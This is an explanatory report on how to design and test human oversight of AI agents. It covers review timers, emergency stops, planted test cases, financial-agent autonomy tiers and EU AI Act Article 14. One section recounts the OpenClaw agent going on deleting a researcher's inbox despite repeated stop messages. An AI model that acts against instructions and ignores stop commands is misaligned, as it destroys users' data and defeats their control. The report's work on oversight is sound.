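Without a timer, a case under the original trigger takes just under ten minutes on average, and a timer set to that average would cut off more than a fifth of cases. Three times the average is a better starting point, because at most 5% of cases would then time out. If that is longer than the reversal window allows, no timer will solve the problem, and the shop needs one of the remedies for a slow queue.

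A handover needs two timers. Suppose the shop uses alerts, can recall a refund for 30 minutes, and passes any unanswered case to a manager after 20 minutes. Under the original trigger, the manager receives about four cases a day. If the manager is free and takes five minutes on average, about 0.6 cases a day get no answer within the 30 minutes, compared with 1.4 without the handover. Under the stricter trigger, the manager would receive 18 or 19 cases a day, which amounts to a second reviewer's job.

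These figures apply only while someone is on duty. If the reviewer goes home at six, a case that arrives at five past six will still be unanswered when any reasonable timer runs out. The system should check the rota and pass such a case on immediately.

### What the emergency-stop standard requires

A timer doesn't help with a harmful action that the trigger missed. People need a stop control to halt it, and the EU's AI Act will require one for high-risk systems. ISO 13850 is a good model because it covers what a stop must do when the person using it has no time to think.

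| Requirement | On a machine, under ISO 13850 | For a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | A single human action starts the stop, at any time | Whoever sees the trouble has a working control, including on a phone |
| Independence | The stop overrides all other functions in every operating mode | The stop works even if the agent ignores it |
| Scope | Each device covers the whole machine or a clearly identified part | The stop also covers queued tasks, copies and other agents |
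| What it leaves behind | Dangerous movement ends without creating new hazards | Staff can tell which work is finished, cancelled or uncertain |
| Restart | Resetting the device doesn't start the machine | Staff investigate, then start the agent with a separate command |

ISO asks designers to consider where people can see, hear or smell a hazard when deciding how much of a machine each stop device should stop. Packaging Strategies' *Machinery*, a trade article, calls for an emergency stop at every operator station. In a shop, the first sign of a faulty refund agent may be a call from a puzzled customer, so the staff who answer the phone need a stop control at least as much as the engineers do.

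The stop should also need only one action, unlike the Citigroup trader's cancellation, which took several attempts.

ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards and forbids designers from using it to replace them. Having a stop button therefore doesn't justify removing the shop's hard block on the day's total refunds.

### An agent that went on clearing an inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, reported that an AI agent had kept clearing out her email after she told it to stop. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people can connect to their own accounts. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a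 small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact, or shorten, the record of the conversation to make room, and she said her instruction was lost in the process.

When OpenClaw started deleting the inbox of Meta's AI safety director, she sent it the messages "do not do that", "stop, don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", according to Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě*. None of them worked. She couldn't halt the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on and ended all its processes there.

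PC Gamer (2026) quotes a reply on X claiming that the word "stop" on its own would have aborted the task, and that users should repeat it if several tasks are queued. If so, OpenClaw did have a stop control, but it depended on exact wording and might have needed several attempts. Users should not have to remember a specific command in an emergency, and a large button beside the conversation would have been much harder to get wrong.

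The story rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that it isn't real. The details also conflict. Root.cz writes that the agent deleted everything, but the agent itself wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, which people can often recover. The agent also claimed to remember the instruction it had broken, whereas Yue said the instruction had been lost. Without a log of the run, neither account of the cause is certain. The failure is still plausible, because a message typed to an agent can stop it only if the surrounding software intercepts the message or the agent obeys.

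Afterwards the agent wrote her rule into a memory file. Text in that file survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, so the agent is less likely to lose the rule. But the rule still works only if the agent follows it. Besanson ranks controls by how hard they are for an agent to get around. Written instructions are the weakest, followed by checks in the code that runs the agent and then by checks inside the tools it uses. Controls outside the agent's process, such as network rules and account permissions, are the strongest. If Yue could have withdrawn the agent's access to her mail account from her phone, she might not have needed to run to the computer.

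### Queued and half-finished work

ISO distinguishes two ways for a machine to stop. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the machine keeps power while it slows down under control, then loses power once it has stopped. Designers choose between them by assessing the risks. A heavy roller, for example, might stop sooner with powered brakes than by coasting.

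Software designers face a similar choice. If the shop kills its agent just after the agent has sent a refund but before it has recorded it, the restarted agent will find no record and may pay the customer twice. A controlled stop would let the agent finish the record first, but it relies on a faulty program to work correctly for a few more seconds. It is safer for the payment system to reject new refunds as soon as someone presses the button, while the agent gets, say, ten seconds to finish its records before the operating system kills it.

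A software agent's work can continue elsewhere after the agent is stopped, whereas cutting a machine's power usually stops all its movement. The shop's agent may already have queued 40 refunds at the payment company and asked another agent to email gift codes, and killing the first agent won't stop either task. To stop these too, the shop can label every task with the run that created it and have each program check that the run is still permitted before acting. No stop control can stop refunds that have already reached a bank, so staff must try to recall them.

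After a stop takes effect, staff need a list of what the agent finished, what the stop cancelled and what remains uncertain. Otherwise they may repeat payments that went through or overlook customers who are still waiting.

An automatic restart can undo a stop. Companies often set up servers to restart any program that ends unexpectedly, which helps after a crash but would also restart a faulty agent that someone had stopped. Under ISO 13850, the stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, no start command works in the meantime, and the reset itself doesn't start the machine. The machine's instructions must also include an inspection before the reset. The shop therefore needs one command to lift the stop and another to start the agent, with a check of the old queue in between.

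### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through about 45 minutes of unintended trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the events. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program on eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In the days before the accident, a technician installed new code on seven of the servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that kept count and didn't retest the rest. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on the old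 function, so when customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server kept sending smaller orders even after the customers' orders had been filled. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

The first warnings were 97 emails about a related error, which an internal system sent to Knight staff between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concludes that Knight could have prevented the accident if it had made the emails part of its monitoring. That seems right, although the emails' wording would not have helped. They described the error as "Power Peg disabled", using the name of the old function, and a reader could have taken this to mean that the function was safely off.

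When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. No automatic control enforced that limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or generate alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the buildup was coming from.

Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technicians searched for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

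By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. If these positions had built up steadily, disconnecting after five minutes would have left it with positions about a ninth as large. Stopping the orders didn't close the positions, and Knight took its loss on them. A trading firm therefore needs a plan for the positions it still holds after a stop, just as the shop needs a plan for payments that have already gone out.

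It would have been better to disconnect the system before looking for the cause, because technicians can test a repair on a disconnected system without making the damage worse. An automatic limit could have acted sooner than any technician. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups that took effect when results went beyond set limits, but it had nothing equivalent on the program that failed.

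### Who may stop the system

A stop control is of little use if operators are afraid to use it. Knight's faulty program normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so a technician who disconnected it unnecessarily would have interrupted a lot of legitimate business. Without a rule to justify disconnecting it, trying a repair first may have seemed more cautious. The SEC doesn't report that anyone at Knight held back for fear of blame.

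ISO requires designers to make the emergency stop safe enough that people can decide to use it without considering the effects. The clause is about machinery, but if people aren't supposed to weigh the consequences before they press the button, it is unfair for managers to punish them for those consequences later.

Employees often have more to lose from a mistaken stop than from a late one. Everyone can see who halted the refunds on a busy Saturday, but if that employee waits and the agent turns out to be faulty, most of the blame will fall on the software or its developers. So an employee who is 30% sure that something is wrong may wait, even though stopping would be much better for the shop.

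Some employers, particularly in construction and energy, give workers "stop-work authority". Any worker may halt a job that seems unsafe, and the employer promises not to penalise a stop made in good faith. The promise is hard to believe if downtime still counts against the worker's team, so managers should exclude downtime from these stops when measuring performance against targets. They should judge a stop by what the worker could see at the time rather than by whether there turned out to be a fault.

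Authority to restart can be much narrower than authority to stop. The shop could let anyone who handles refunds or answers customers' calls stop the agent, but require a manager to restart it. It could also set a few written conditions under which staff must stop the agent, such as more than $5,000 in refunds within ten minutes. A written condition protects employees better than general encouragement to speak up, because they don't have to justify a stop that the rule required.

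### Whether easy stopping invites needless halts

If everyone can stop the system, some people will do so for no good reason. The harm depends on what a halt costs. The shop's agent handles 25 actions in 15 minutes, so at the earlier figure of $2 for each action held, a 15-minute halt costs $50. A faulty agent that issued 25 refunds of $400 in that time would cost the shop $10,000 if it couldn't recover the money. A halt is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of such a fault exceeds 0.5%, and the shop would break even if 199 out of 200 halts were needless.

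The objection is much stronger where stopping is expensive or dangerous. If a halt cost $5,000, the fault would have to be at least 50% likely to justify stopping. Needlessly halting a fleet of taxis in traffic could block an ambulance.

Designers can reduce the disruption a halt causes without making the control harder to use. ISO allows a device to stop only part of a linked production line if stopping the whole line would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. The shop could likewise have one button that pauses refunds to new cards and another that stops the agent completely, as long as each is clearly labelled. An employee who can't tell which one is needed should stop the agent completely.

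ISO addresses accidental presses through the position of the device and protective shrouds, which guard against bumps but still allow a deliberate press. A confirmation box on a screen would also prevent accidental stops, but it would add a second step during an emergency. A better choice for the shop is a stop that acts on the first click and is easy to lift if the click was a mistake.

The calculation leaves out one harm of frequent needless halts. Staff who have restarted a healthy agent 50 times may restart a faulty one without checking it, just as prescribers override familiar warnings. The shop should record the reason for each halt and fix recurring causes. If staff keep stopping the agent because its screen freezes at noon, repairing the screen will prevent more needless halts than restricting the stop button, without discouraging anyone from pressing the button when the agent is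 at fault.

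## Testing whether human oversight works

An assessor who finds a gate, a timer and a stop button in the shop's refund system knows that people could stop a bad refund, but not whether they do. To find out, the assessor has to measure how people use these controls. The assessor first writes down what reviewers are meant to catch and how long the shop has to undo it, because the measurements mean little without those two facts.

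### Six measurements

| Measurement | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Time from flag to decision, at the 95th percentile | Whether nearly all decisions come within the reversal window | Whether the decisions are right |
| Time spent on each case | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the screen | Whether a slow reviewer was thinking or away from the desk |
| Share of cases refused or edited | That reviewers sometimes disagree with the agent | Whether they disagree in the right cases |
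| Share of planted cases caught | How well reviewers recognise known kinds of bad case | How they do on kinds that nobody thought to plant |
| Time to acknowledge an alert | Whether anyone is watching | Whether that person understood the alert |
| Time from pressing stop to the agent's last effect | How much harm can follow the decision to stop | Whether anyone would press the button soon enough |

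The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of cases are finished. With the original trigger and one reviewer, the shop's flags take just under ten minutes on average but 29 minutes at the 95th percentile, barely inside the 30-minute recall period. The assessor should calculate the 95th percentile separately for nights and busy days, and check what happened to cases that ran out of time. If the log leaves out those cases, a shop that drops every case after 30 minutes will appear to have had no late cases.

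Very short review times are the easiest to interpret. The better refund screen takes about half a minute to read, so a reviewer who approves it in five seconds has skipped most of it. A long review is weaker evidence of care. In the experiment on approval prompts by Hossain and colleagues, the slowest group didn't catch the largest number of harmful requests.

Someone can acknowledge an alert just by clicking to silence it, so the assessor should also time how long it takes someone to undo the action that triggered the alert. One of Citigroup's monitoring teams responded to its alerts only after the trader had cancelled the order.

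### What an approval rate means

If the shop gates all 1,000 actions and ten are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. A reviewer who approves all ten wrong actions and refuses ten legitimate ones has the same approval rate. If the reviewer sees only the 58.5 flagged cases, nine of which are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves about 85%.

Suppose the log of flagged cases shows a 97% approval rate. The reviewer then refuses about 1.8 cases a day. Even if every refusal is correct, the reviewer catches at most a fifth of the nine wrong actions. In general, if *a* is the approval rate and *s* is the share of reviewed cases that are bad, then

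share of bad cases caught ≤ (1 − *a*) / *s*

With every action gated, *s* is 1% and the limit comes to 300%, so a 97% approval rate is compatible with catching everything.

Edits are slightly better evidence of attention than refusals, since a reviewer who corrects the amount of a refund has evidently read it. But a reviewer can edit the wording of a message and still overlook the account it concerns. Changes in either measure over time are ambiguous. If refusals fall from nine a day to five, the agent may have improved or the reviewer may be paying less attention.

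A second person can settle this by carefully rechecking a random sample of approved cases. At a 97% approval rate, at least 13% of the shop's approvals would be bad, so a sample of 100 should contain about 13 or more. This works for refunds because a careful check can usually establish what happened.

The same method works badly for actions that the trigger didn't flag, because a small clean sample is poor evidence that the trigger misses little. If an auditor checks 300 of them and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. With 941.5 unflagged actions a day, the trigger would then miss more than nine wrong ones every day, about as many as it flags.

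### Planted cases

With planted cases, the assessor knows how many are bad because the assessor chose them. The shop could copy a fraudulent refund from last year, change the names and send it to the reviewer as a $640 refund to a new card. If the reviewer approves it, the payment system discards the payment and the reviewer sees on screen that it was a test.

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to flag the bag, and the software then reveals that the item was fake. The airport can measure screeners' performance during ordinary shifts, and screeners see threats they might otherwise never see at work. However, the software tests only whether they recognise an item on the screen. An undercover tester who carries a mock weapon through the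 checkpoint also tests whether staff search the bag properly afterwards.

A reviewer's score is uncertain when it is based on few planted cases. A reviewer who catches 24 of 30 scores 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 90%. A colleague who catches 27 has an interval of 74% to 97%, so the difference between them may be luck. If the reviewer catches 240 of 300, the interval is narrower, at 75% to 84%, but at one planted case per working day, 300 cases would take more than a year. A team can reach 300 sooner by combining its members' results. This gives a good estimate of the team's overall catch rate, but the estimate for each member is still poor.

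Planting test cases too often makes the reviewer more suspicious than on days without tests, so the results don't reflect the reviewer's usual behaviour. In the earlier signal detection example, the reviewer approves 44% of the bad refunds that the shop's trigger flags. Planting one case a day lowers this only to 42%. Planting ten a day would raise the share of bad cases from 15.4% to 28%, and the reviewer would approve 30% of the bad refunds. It would also lengthen the average wait from 4.8 minutes to 6.7.

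Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. If every planted customer has an account with no purchase history, staff will soon refuse those accounts and still pay real thieves who have taken over old accounts. Assessors should build planted cases from a variety of real cases and retire those that reviewers have seen.

The assessor has to report how many harmless cases a reviewer refused, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every planted bad case. The assessor can also plant a few harmless ones that look odd, such as a request from a customer who really has lost a card. Before each test, someone must check that the payment system will discard the planted payment, because otherwise the test could send real money to a made-up account.

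### Tests proposed for financial agents

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, proposes that a bank include such measurements in the evidence it holds on each of its AI agents. This evidence would form part of a profile that states how independently an agent works, in what setting, with which permitted actions and under which controls. The draft defines five tiers of autonomy, from T0, where the software can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts within fixed limits without anyone's approval at the time.

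The boundary between T2 and T3 matters most for human review. At T2, a person approves every material action, while a T3 agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. If the log shows that reviewers accept proposals by reflex, the agent counts as T3, and the bank can't claim T2 merely because its software has an approval button.

The evidence for T2 includes how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or refuse, whether the screen shows the affected resource and the consequences, and the quality of a sample of reviews. The bank also plants harmless proposals with material errors and blocks them before they take effect. For T3, testers measure whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how soon someone acknowledges the request, and how long that person takes to gain competent control. They also check what information reaches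 the person, whether the agent's work survives the handoff, and what the agent does in the meantime.

Measuring acknowledgement and competent control separately is better than timing only the first click. A manager might open an alert about a refund agent within 30 seconds but need another ten minutes to work out which refunds are affected.

Planted cases are the most important part of the T2 evidence, because the rest can mislead. A perfect reviewer of the shop's 1,000 actions would approve 99% of them, so someone reading the log might think the reviewer was approving by reflex. Moving an agent from T2 to T3 doesn't solve the problem of a poor reviewer, because T3 still relies on a person to take over when asked, and someone who approves everything may do that badly too. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a well-designed T4 agent with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent that relies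 on an unreliable person.

The draft has three levels of assurance. At the lowest, the bank describes its own agent and runs no tests. At the next, the bank tests the agent itself, and at the highest, a qualified outside assessor runs the tests. The overall level is the lowest that the agent reaches on any part of its profile, so a bank can't use independent tests of its access controls to make up for untested reviewers. Even an outside assessor needs the approval logs from actual use, because laboratory tests can't reproduce a reviewer's normal working conditions.

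So far this is a proposal without results. Hsu and colleagues leave open which patterns in a log show careful review, and whether tests of complacency predict how people handle unusual cases in real work. They also don't set a pass mark for planted cases. Their two sample profiles expire after a month, and one planted case per working day gives only about 20 in that time. A reviewer who caught 16 would have a confidence interval of 58% to 92%, too wide to show reliably whether they met a pass mark of 75%. Banks that want monthly results will have to combine results from several reviewers or include results from earlier months.

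### Drills of the stop control and tests under surge load

A stop drill should start with a symptom, because staff who are simply told to press the stop button skip the hardest part, which is recognizing that they need to. For example, the assessor could have a test copy of the refund agent start paying $400 to made-up customers, and have someone phone the help desk about an unexpected refund. The staff on duty would then have to notice the pattern, find the stop control and use it.

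The assessor times each stage. Suppose staff take six minutes to recognise the fault and two to decide to stop the agent. The agent's process ends within three seconds, but refunds it has already queued keep going out for another four minutes. If the agent issues 25 refunds every 15 minutes and the queue pays at the same rate, the shop loses 20 refunds, or $8,000. A test that ended when the screen displayed "stopped" would miss a third of that loss. The other two thirds comes from the eight minutes before anyone pressed the button, which a faster stop control can't shorten.

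Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in guidance on managing risks from AI agents, define interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through controls that the agent can't tamper with. After the halt in a full drill, staff should therefore recall the test payments, list what remains uncertain and restart the agent. The assessor should also check that the stop works when the agent ignores it. The shop can test this by having the copy disregard every instruction.

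Drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability. A single drill from a phone may show that the control works only on office computers. But a control that failed at random one time in four would still pass ten drills in a row about 6% of the time. The shop should also run some drills unannounced and outside office hours, because staff who expect a test at ten in the morning will be watching for it.

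A surge test sends cases faster than reviewers can finish them. Suppose the shop's reviewer can finish 12 flags an hour and receives 30 in one hour. That leaves 18 unfinished, and if new flags then return to their normal rate of 5.85 an hour, the backlog takes almost three more hours to clear. The assessor should keep measuring until the queue returns to normal, since refunds that arrive while the backlog clears will also be late.

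The test needs planted cases as well, because a reviewer can keep the queue short by checking less. If the 95th percentile barely rises but the share of planted cases caught falls from 80% to 40%, reviewers have kept up with the surge by reviewing less carefully. Real customers shouldn't have to wait behind test cases, so the shop could bring in extra staff for the day or run the test on a separate queue. A separate queue is safer but less realistic, because the reviewer knows nobody is waiting.

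Testers should also consider the size and cause of the surge. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller power failures, so they would have passed a test on that scale. If the shop's most likely emergency is a payment system failure, testers should also cut off the records reviewers rely on, because extra reviewers won't help much if none of them can see whether the parcel arrived.

### What Article 14 requires

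The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A bank's software for deciding who gets a loan could fall into this category, but an agent that only handles shop refunds probably would not. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. The supplier can build these measures in or specify them for the organisation that uses the system.

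| What Article 14 requires | How an assessor could test it | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can understand the system's limits and monitor it for faults | Planted cases | What share they must catch |
| They can remain aware of a tendency to over-rely on its output | Planted cases in which the system's explanation is wrong | How much over-reliance is too much |
| They can interpret its output correctly | Questions about what a given output means | How well they must do |
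| They can disregard, override or reverse its output | Time to decision, compared with the reversal window | How soon they must be able to act |
| They can intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure | A stop drill | How soon it must halt and which states are safe |
| For certain biometric identification systems, two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | The same false match planted with both | How to keep their judgements independent |

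The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The requirement to check separately matters because a second check adds much less if one person sees the other's answer. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, 4% get past both when they judge independently, but 20% do when the second person always agrees with the first.

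The article does not require designers to hold each action until a person approves it. A gate, an alert or a stop control may be part of the oversight, depending on the system. The article also does not limit how many cases one person may review.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade body. Under the transitional rules, which Eduverse sets out in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if it changes significantly afterwards, with some exceptions.

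The delay gives standards bodies more time to define "effective". Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect the testing methods to fall between two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that overseers have been told about over-reliance. This is cheap, but a company could pass by installing a button and giving overseers an hour of training. The other extreme is to watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors and override them correctly. This provides evidence of whether oversight works, but it requires people who know how to run such studies, and the company may have to repeat the work after a software update or a change of staff.

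Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, companies can't know whether they comply, and almost any arrangement could count as compliant. After an accident, a company could describe whatever it had as the best oversight possible. They suggest an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That seems too weak for the central question of whether anyone catches errors, because a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. Planted cases, stop drills and the measurements in the log would cost less than a formal experiment and could be the minimum for every high-risk system.

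This middle course is limited because people don't agree on the right answer for some harms, a problem that Langer and colleagues point out for testing in general. A tester can plant a stolen card and know that the reviewer should refuse it, but to plant an unfair credit decision, the tester first has to choose a definition of fairness, and the common definitions can't all hold at once.

Besanson reads "effective" more precisely, using the earlier test, which compares the average wait with the reversal window. The shop with the stricter trigger and one reviewer would fail it. Besanson accepts that lawyers dispute how to turn the article into rules for software. Speed is a sensible minimum, but it can't be the whole test, because Anthropic's testers answered their prompts and still approved most of the dangerous commands.

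### Can an oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. In 2021 he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He found that the policies assume people can oversee the algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that people can't. The policies then lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial software without fixing it, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. In comments to the Financial Times, summarised by the Ford School (2025), he noted that overseers often have many cases and little time.

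In the refund example, suppose that without a reviewer, the shop would trust its agent with only the 200 simplest requests a day, and two would go wrong. With a reviewer, it lets the agent handle all 1,000, and ten go wrong. If the reviewer catches half of the nine that the trigger flags, 5.5 bad refunds a day get through. The reviewer stops 4.5 bad refunds a day, but more than twice as many get through as would without a reviewer, because the shop would then have used the agent less widely.

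That comparison assumes staff would have handled the other 800 requests perfectly. If they would have got more than 3.5 of them wrong, about one in 230, the agent with its imperfect reviewer does better. So the dispute depends on how often an agency's staff make mistakes without the software, and how much more the agency will use the software because a person is watching. The agency can investigate both before it buys anything.

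Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that justification for public review before adopting the algorithm. This is stricter than Article 14, which requires effective oversight but not a justification for having the system. The Act answers part of his objection because it also requires risk management, accuracy and good data, and directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite those measures. A supplier therefore can't lawfully use a reviewer as an excuse for skipping the measures. Whether this works will depend on how closely regulators check the reviewers.

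The criticism is still current. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) observes that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American rules for AI in government. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, a commentary on European data protection, argues that companies can avoid some consumer protections simply by setting up a department to review automated decisions, and that this shifts the burden to reviewers who have little power.

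Another answer is to have people review only selected steps. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can approve every step of a long task, and recommend choosing the points for human decisions according to the risk and reversibility of the action. Approval requirements can then relax as an agent proves reliable. This answers the objection that the workload is impossible, but it doesn't show that people judge well at the points that remain. An agent's record of reliability is also only as good as the checks that produced it. If reviewers have been approving bad refunds, the agent will look reliable enough to need fewer approvals.

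The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the shop, the log would record that the reviewer approved the refund to the thief, but it might not record that 20 other cases were waiting or that the screen left out the missing parcel.

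Investigators can examine an employer's failures as well as the actions of the person who approved a decision. In the Citigroup case, a trader had entered the order and overridden the warnings, but regulators fined the bank and described in detail the limits it had failed to set. Those regulators had legal powers over the bank and access to its records, which a shop assistant accused of carelessness does not have. Employers can reduce the danger of unfair blame by recording what the reviewer saw for each decision, how long the queue was and how much time was available.

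Testing can add to the problem Elish describes if managers use the scores to punish people. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against such use. These protections matter even more when a score of 24 out of 30 can't reliably distinguish one reviewer from another. If most of the team misses the same planted refund, the shop should first check the screen, the trigger and the workload.
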